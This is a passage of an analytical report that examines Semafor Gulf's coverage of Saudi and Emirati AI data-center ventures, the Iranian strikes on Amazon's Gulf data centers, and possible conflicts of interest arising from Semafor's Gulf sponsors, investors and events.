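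The fund was also late. Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) covered the plan in May 2025, and Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) reported that Amin had told the Financial Times the fund would start that summer. Martin's story mentioned the earlier $10 billion plan but not the missed date, which a prospective investor would especially want to know when judging a new promise to launch "this year".

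Six days later Fortune published a less cheerful account of the same company, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). It reported that Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Amin hoped to do in Riyadh and New York by 2029. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Humain wanted to raise $2.5 billion from investors for data centers. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund had explicitly asked its companies to draw less on state money. He added that a listing in 2029 would come before most of the construction spending.

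Semafor had also reported on Humain's financing. Martin's exclusive described borrowing against customer contracts and a $3 billion partnership with the investment firm Blackstone, which Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) had reported the previous October. His longer interview, two days before Fortune's article, covered Amin's wish to rely less on the sovereign fund. Amin wanted shareholders to provide 30% of the financing and third parties 70%, but admitted, "We're not there yet". Fortune's account differs mainly in emphasis, since Hancock started from the need for money and explained where it came from, while Martin started from the size of the fund.

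Amin estimated that a data center costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, and said Humain had declared "a build towards 3 gigawatts". At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, of which third parties would have to supply at least $23 billion. The Blackstone partnership and the $2.5 billion fund together would cover less than a quarter of that.

The estimate also leaves out most of the chips. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, around three to four times as much. Large tenants will buy some of the hardware themselves, but Humain has to pay for whatever it uses in its own inference business.

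Amin justifies Humain's startup fund by saying it will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or bring staff to the kingdom. Soliman, who also works for the advisory firm McLarty Associates, described this to Fortune as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The requirement could create real demand, but it also means that some of Humain's future customers will be spending money that Humain gave them. xAI is already both an investment and a planned tenant. Neither Martin nor Hancock explored how much of the sold-out capacity depends on such arrangements.

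### Gigawatts planned, megawatts running

Humain's targets are easier to find than its output. None of Martin's three September pieces gave a figure for Humain's operating capacity. It does have some, as Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia through HUMAIN* (2026) reported that machines with AMD chips were serving customers in the kingdom by the start of September.

Humain plans more capacity. In August it expanded a project with the Saudi IT company MIS fivefold, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*, but engineering and construction of the added capacity had not yet started. In October it announced another plan with Nvidia, mostly for one unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The figures below describe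 different stages, and some may overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Stage in late 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Running in Saudi Arabia, all operators and all purposes, early 2026 | 467 MW |
| Under construction by Humain and DataVolt at Neom | 100 MW |
| Contracted with MIS | 250 MW |
| Planned with Nvidia | 84 MW |
| Planned with AMD and Cisco, from 2027 | Up to 250 MW |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 1,900 MW |
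| Humain's target for 2034 | More than 6,000 MW |

The first row comes from official Saudi data that Hancock quoted, and it includes ordinary cloud and corporate data centers. Over about four years, Humain plans to build roughly four times the capacity that the whole country had at the start of 2026. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion by 2030, assuming that developers deliver only around half of the capacity they have announced.

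#### DataVolt's 13 months

DataVolt is a Riyadh developer founded by two wealthy Saudi families. Its chief executive, Rajit Nanda, told Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, that it would finish a 100-megawatt data center in Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building in its northwest, within 13 months, or by about October 2027. He called that the world's fastest timeline for such a facility. DataVolt would sell all the computing abroad, over existing undersea cables, and use no Chinese components.

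Construction has started. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) announced it on 31 August, and MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported it the next day. But MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN and DataVolt begin 100MW AI data centre development at NEOM’s Oxagon* said the companies expected the first 100 megawatts to be available in 2028. That date and Nanda's earlier one can both be right if Nanda meant the building and the partners meant a working service with chips installed. Martin gave only the earlier date.

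When DataVolt and Neom signed a $5 billion agreement in February 2025, they planned to have 300 megawatts running in 2028, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DataVolt plans 1.5GW data center campus in Neom’s Oxagon* (2025). They now expect a third of that by the same year, which is less impressive than a speed record. The $1 billion price is close to Amin's rate for a data center without chips, and DataVolt had not yet closed the financing when Nanda spoke.

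The cloud company Nebius has since signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts, half of the first stage, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, what Amazon called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the UAE and started a fire. The next day, Semafor linked the damage to the Iranian strikes in *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) and wrote that the strikes were undermining the region's image "as a haven for computing power".

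Half of the short item dealt with remedies. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, suggested contracts that let operators move critical AI systems to an allied country within minutes. Semafor added that digital embassies and G42's data centers abroad now looked "prescient". These measures can protect a customer's service by moving the computing out of the Gulf, but they don't help anyone who has invested in a data center there.

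The damage was wider than first reported. Drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to Hancock. Amazon moved work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Joseph Farsakh wrote in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services. Amazon advised clients to consider moving their workloads out of the Middle East.

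### Were the fears overblown?

Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), published on 19 March, was more optimistic. The research firm DC Byte told Semafor that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers and that operators had rerouted major workloads. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz would raise costs for the two gigawatts of capacity under development, but DC Byte's chief executive saw no systemic weakness. Semafor also reported that Amazon's share price had risen since the attacks because analysts expected companies to pay for storage in more than one place.

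Much of this evidence weighs against the headline. An unnamed private equity manager described growing interest in European data centers, and Semafor itself expected the UAE to look "beyond its own backyard" for sites. If investors respond to a war by putting their data centers elsewhere, they are taking the risk seriously. Amazon can also benefit when nervous customers leave the Gulf. The count of 233 gives a small server hall the same weight as a major Amazon site, although the two would not be equally attractive targets. The article had no "Room for Disagreement" section.

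Farsakh wrote that the Amazon strikes were unlikely to be accidents, because Iran had published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. He asked what war-risk insurance would look like at this scale, and how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment within range of Iranian missiles. He still expected Gulf governments to keep investing in AI while seeking more independence from Washington, and noted that the Canadian investor Brookfield was going ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar.

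In a May analysis for the Middle East Institute, Soliman took a view closer to Semafor's. He argued that the war had not changed the Gulf's three advantages: patient state capital, cheap energy, and a location from which data reaches South Asia and back in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. That comparison overstates the Gulf's advantage, since a data center in India would be closer still. He also conceded that Iranian attacks on power plants could undermine the energy advantage, and that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war went.

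Soliman concluded that defending data centers was "eminently feasible" because about 94% to 95% of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones Iran had launched by 6 May had failed to hit anything. But 403 missiles and drones got through in a little over two months. A country can tolerate that rate more easily than the owner of a single site worth tens of billions of dollars, particularly if the site is on a published list.

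Construction progress by late 2026 supported Semafor's claim that Gulf developers would keep building. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Humain had started work at Neom and switched on its AMD machines during the conflict, and that Amazon was preparing to launch its Saudi cloud project that year. Amin told Martin that Humain was "hardening" its data centers and spreading them across the country, and that demand had not slowed. He said its computing cost customers about 30% less than elsewhere, which gives them a reason to accept some risk.

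There is less evidence about private investors, whose fears were the subject of the headline. State money started most of these projects, Amin has an interest in reporting strong demand, and Nebius has signed only a preliminary agreement. Most of the new evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, but the Amazon sites that Iran hit were in the UAE and Bahrain. In the UAE, the first part of Stargate had still not opened in late October, though the war may not be the reason.

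## Who pays for Semafor Gulf, and how close is it to the people it covers?

Semafor Gulf has no paywall, so its money comes from sponsors. Tobitt explained that brands pay to reach political and business leaders through Semafor's newsletters, shows, website and events. In 2025, its first profitable year, Semafor as a whole had revenue of $40 million and earned $2 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, according to Keidan (2026), in *Semafor achieves profitability and record growth*. Revenue was split about evenly between events and advertising, according to Axios' *Semafor raises $30M at a $330M valuation*.

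None of these totals shows the Gulf edition separately. Ben Smith said in August 2026, in The Verge's *It's about ethics in journalism, with Ben Smith*, that Semafor keeps costs low in its regional editions and expands them "with local revenue". Many of the Gulf organisations with large advertising budgets belong to governments or ruling families and are also the edition's main subjects. With about 40,000 readers, the edition can't earn much from volume, so it sells the attention of a few powerful people, some of whom run the sponsoring companies.

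### The launch partners

When the edition opened, Pattni named four launch partners, none of them Saudi: First Abu Dhabi Bank, G42, Mubadala and Invest Qatar, Qatar's investment promotion agency. She described the deals as "digital and event collaborations" but gave no prices or end dates, so it is unclear whether they still run. The three Abu Dhabi partners are closely connected, since Mubadala owns part of G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the bank.

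In the first newsletter, published the same day, Smith wrote that friends assumed he had been visiting the Gulf to raise money, and that it was nice to answer, "No, we're chasing the story." He presumably meant money from investors, but his company had just announced four commercial partners from the region. The issue led with good news for one of them, G42, and a brief further down reported that Mubadala's "push into European investments is gaining steam". The newsletter's text identified neither company as a partner.

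Fifteen months later, Semafor again did not mention the partnership when its business editor, Hoffman (2025), quoted a Mubadala executive in *Abu Dhabi has become a ‘co-architect’ of global capital deals*. She had interviewed the executive on stage in Abu Dhabi. She did criticize Gulf states in the column, writing that they had spent decades trying to buy relevance, with profit a secondary goal, and had often ended up with neither.

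Semafor could easily have added a one-sentence disclosure, and a launch partner whose deal also covers events is closer to a newsroom than an ordinary advertiser is. There are reasonable excuses for the omission, since the deal with Mubadala may have ended by then and newspapers don't add a note every time they write about an advertiser.

### The investors

Semafor announced $30 million of new investment in January 2026, at a valuation of $330 million. The investors Axios named include the private equity founders Henry Kravis and David Rubenstein, the polling company Gallup, and Penny Pritzker's investment firm. None of them received a board seat. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, RedBird IMI, a media investor backed by Abu Dhabi, had reportedly held talks about investing in Semafor, but Axios did not name it as an investor.

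Badr Jafar, the investor who has caused Semafor the most trouble, is not on it either. He runs Crescent Enterprises, a conglomerate based in the emirate of Sharjah, and is the UAE foreign minister's special envoy for business and philanthropy. Semafor disclosed his investment when it interviewed him in March 2026. *UAE business envoy sees private sector role in global crises* (2025), from an interview at Davos the year before, gave his company and his government post but did not mention an investment. He may not have been an investor yet.

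His stake is hard to reconcile with what Ben Smith told The Verge in August: "We don't have any investment money from the Gulf". The transcript continues with "and for many sovereigns", which is probably a mishearing of "or from any sovereigns". If Smith meant only governments, he may well be right, since Jafar could have invested as a private businessman. Taken literally, the statement contradicts Semafor's disclosure from five months earlier, unless Jafar has since sold his stake or holds it through a company outside the Gulf.

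### Abu Dhabi Finance Week

Semafor held its first Gulf event on 11 December 2025, during Abu Dhabi Finance Week, a conference the emirate uses to attract global investors. The event was part of a tour called The Next 3 Billion and included breakfast and a morning of panels on digital payments and access to banking. Semafor (2025) listed a senior official of the regulator at Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial center, among the speakers. The center's chairman led the conference.

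The event's moderators included Sergie and Guillaume Doane, Semafor's director of strategic partnerships for the Middle East and Africa, whose title is commercial. Ben Smith told The Verge that once a publication has launched, its business and editorial sides have "got to be really independent". That independence is harder for an audience to believe when the editor and a partnerships executive both moderate the same event. Semafor named no sponsors on the event's page.

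Six days before the event, Sergie (2025) called the conference "the can't-miss finale in the global calendar of convenings" in *Abu Dhabi Finance Week has evolved into a marker*. He credited Mubadala's chief executive, among others, with supporting it, and listed Rubenstein among the "power players to spot". He did not mention that Mubadala had been a launch partner, that Rubenstein was a Semafor investor, or that Semafor was about to hold an event there. He disclosed only one connection, to the actor and DJ Idris Elba, a "Semafor friend". The column looks like promotion even if nobody paid for it.

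Semafor has since expanded its commercial staff in Dubai. Keidan announced in April 2026 that Joanna Johnson had joined from the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, a government agency, to run events in the Middle East. Andy Rodgers came from Bloomberg Media to find new partnerships with "leading institutions" in the region. Neither has an editorial job, and events companies naturally hire people who know the local market. But Johnson's former employer is the kind of body that sponsors such events, and Semafor Gulf covers Abu Dhabi's efforts to attract investment.

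Some Gulf executives also sit on advisory boards for Semafor's events, as Ben Smith acknowledged to The Verge. He compared the boards to similar groups at The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, and said the members have no influence on coverage. When asked whether readers believe that, he said, "I don't know what they think".

He promised in July that the region would get more events, large and small. This year's Abu Dhabi Finance Week runs from 7 to 10 December, and the organisers expect more than 40,000 people. Half of the sessions will be private (Essaid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Finance Week to make half of 2026 sessions private*), which gives news organisations that want to know what happened in them more reason to stay on good terms with the hosts. It is unclear whether Semafor will hold another event there.

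### The columnists

Two of the edition's first five columnists, Faisal Abbas of Arab News and Hadley Gamble of Al Arabiya, worked for Saudi-owned news organisations. Semafor published both affiliations. Arab News has also interviewed Justin Smith at length about Semafor's plans, including for a report on the company's first profit that quoted nobody else.

Outside contributors can also strike a warmer tone than the edition's reporters. On 16 March 2026, while Iran was attacking the UAE, Semafor ran *How about them Emiratis*, a column labelled as opinion by the Emirati entrepreneur Mishaal Al Gergawi. He argued that the world wants more "competent and civilized countries" than it has, and that this is why the UAE exists. The interview with Jafar appeared the next day.

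### The interview with Jafar

Sergie asked Jafar five questions in *Why the world can't afford to lose the UAE model*. Critics quote the last, "Why do you think it's foolish to bet against the UAE?", which does assume the answer. The second question, about what investors should worry about, was better. Jafar replied that the region was losing an estimated $600 million a day in visitor spending, that the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz was severe, and that eight people had died in the UAE.

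In the same answer, Jafar said the country's critical infrastructure, including its "digital systems", had "continued to function without disruption". This was untrue. The strikes on Amazon's data centers about two weeks earlier had disrupted banking and payments, and Semafor itself had reported some of the damage. Sergie did not challenge the claim or add a correction. For readers interested in AI, this is a worse failing than the flattering headline, because the claim was about the industry whose safety the war had most clearly put in doubt.

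Jafar may have answered in writing. His answers are long and polished, the last part of one begins "But I want to close with", and they use British spellings such as "honour", although Semafor uses American ones. Written answers would also explain the lack of follow-up questions, but Semafor did not tell readers how it conducted the interview. It did link at the end to an essay by the urban scholar Richard Florida, who argued that Dubai's rootlessness could make it vulnerable to an exodus.

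### What the critics say

In November 2025, Isaac Chotiner of The New Yorker posted on X that a Semafor piece about Saudi Arabia was so credulous that it made him wonder who funded the Gulf edition, according to The Signal, a current-affairs publication in Washington. Ben Smith replied that the funding was no secret and that Chotiner should do his homework. The Signal did not identify the piece, so readers of its account cannot judge whether "credulous" was fair.

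The Signal returned to the subject after the Jafar interview, which it said "read like a press release" despite the disclosure. It also pointed out that Jafar had praised the UAE in an article published the same day in the magazine Monocle. An Emirati minister promoted the article on X, and Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, reposted her, which in a small way helped a government publicise an article by one of his own investors.

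In July, The Signal's editor extended the argument in *Dictators Are Buying into Western Media*, published by the Journal of Democracy (Gould, 2026). He argued that disclosure can make a problem worse, because once a publication openly declares a relationship with an autocratic state, readers come to see it as normal and stop asking what each side gets from it. As further evidence, he noted that at least two UAE ministers had attended Semafor's main Washington event in April. He also cited Semafor's 2023 China initiative, whose advisory board included people linked to the Chinese Communist Party's foreign influence work. Semafor said at the time that no Chinese money funded the initiative and that it kept full editorial independence.

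Gould and The Signal rely on the same few facts and are effectively one critic. (The Signal placed the interview on a Monday, but Gould's date, Tuesday 17 March, is correct.) Gould also writes of an "underlying quid pro quo" without showing that anyone at Semafor changed or dropped a story in return for money. His point about disclosure is stronger. The Jafar interview had a clear disclosure and was still uncritical, so disclosing a conflict of interest evidently doesn't prevent it from affecting the journalism, or from appearing to.

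Smith's reply to Chotiner was only partly right. Anyone can look up who the launch partners are, but not how much they paid. Jafar's stake became easy to find once Semafor mentioned it in an article about him, but its size is still unknown.

### Semafor's defence

Semafor's best precedent is its coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who invested $10 million in the company before his business collapsed in 2022. Justin Smith told staff that Bankman-Fried, "like all of our investors, has no influence over our editorial coverage", according to Mediaite, and pointed to a series of scoops about him. Semafor bought out his stake the following year. But by then Bankman-Fried could no longer help the company, while the Gulf's state companies can still buy sponsorships, grant interviews and send speakers.

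The edition's own reporting is better evidence. In 2026 Semafor reported that Saudi authorities expected to pay contractors 60 billion riyals ($16 billion) by 2030 to cancel work at Neom, more than the 40 billion riyals Neom still planned to spend on new development, which included infrastructure to attract data centers. The kingdom had already spent $64 billion there with little to show for it. The governor of the Public Investment Fund, which controls Neom, had said in April that no projects had been cancelled.

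The figures came from unnamed people, and Neom did not respond. But several contractors have independently disclosed cancellations, and Zawya estimated that the contracts affected in the first quarter of 2026 could be worth more than $5 billion. These reports support the claim that Neom is abandoning work on a large scale, but not the $16 billion bill. Saudi officials are unlikely to have wanted the story published, or to have liked Martin's October column on the limits of the crown prince's power.

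Those stories show that Semafor is willing to upset the Saudi government, but none of its launch partners were Saudi. The report on G42's stalled data center in Kenya is a better test of whether Semafor protects its sponsors, because G42 was a launch partner. Ben Smith also told The Verge that only Semafor had reported on how the UAE stopped photojournalists from distributing images during the war.

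### How access works

Closeness to executives can produce both scoops and favorable coverage. A reporter who regularly meets executives hears about deals early, learns which officials disagree, and gets to know people who may later leak a document. But an executive who grants an interview also chooses the time and subject, and is usually the only person who can supply the figures. The reporter will need that executive for later stories, and so has a reason to be generous even without pressure from a sponsor.

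The G42 security scoop and Martin's interviews with Tareq Amin of Humain depended on people who benefited from the coverage. For the Neom story, Semafor relied on insiders who disclosed what their institution would not. Martin previously worked at Bloomberg, so some of the edition's best contacts probably predate any sponsorship.

Ben Smith accepts in principle that a critical story may make a chief executive pull out of an event, which he told The Verge is "the cost of doing business in journalism". Semafor has more to lose in Abu Dhabi than in New York. An American publication that loses one chief executive can invite another, but if Semafor offends Sheikh Tahnoon, it could lose two launch partners and its access to most of the emirate's AI industry. Smith also likes a description of Semafor's Washington event as "Davos with follow-up questions", but the Jafar interview would have benefited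 from more of those questions.

### Reporting from inside the Gulf

Reporters who live in the region have another reason to be cautious. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with no press protections comparable to those in the US Constitution, and foreign journalists need official permission to live there. Smith said the UAE will arrest photographers who take pictures of buildings hit by drones. Fortune (2023) reported that a Dubai-based television network had cut large parts of an American comedy program because they referred to the Saudi crown prince's alleged role in the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

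News organisations can reduce the danger by having someone abroad write the most sensitive stories. Smith said a paper's Washington correspondent may write an article that its reporter in Tehran could not safely write. Semafor has staff in Washington and San Francisco who could do the same for the Gulf. Bloomberg and the Financial Times work under the same local laws, so these restrictions don't set Semafor apart, but they make it harder to tell how its sponsors' money affects its coverage. A reporter in Abu Dhabi might not ask about Sheikh Tahnoon's business interests because he chairs a sponsor, or because he is the national security adviser of the country where she lives.
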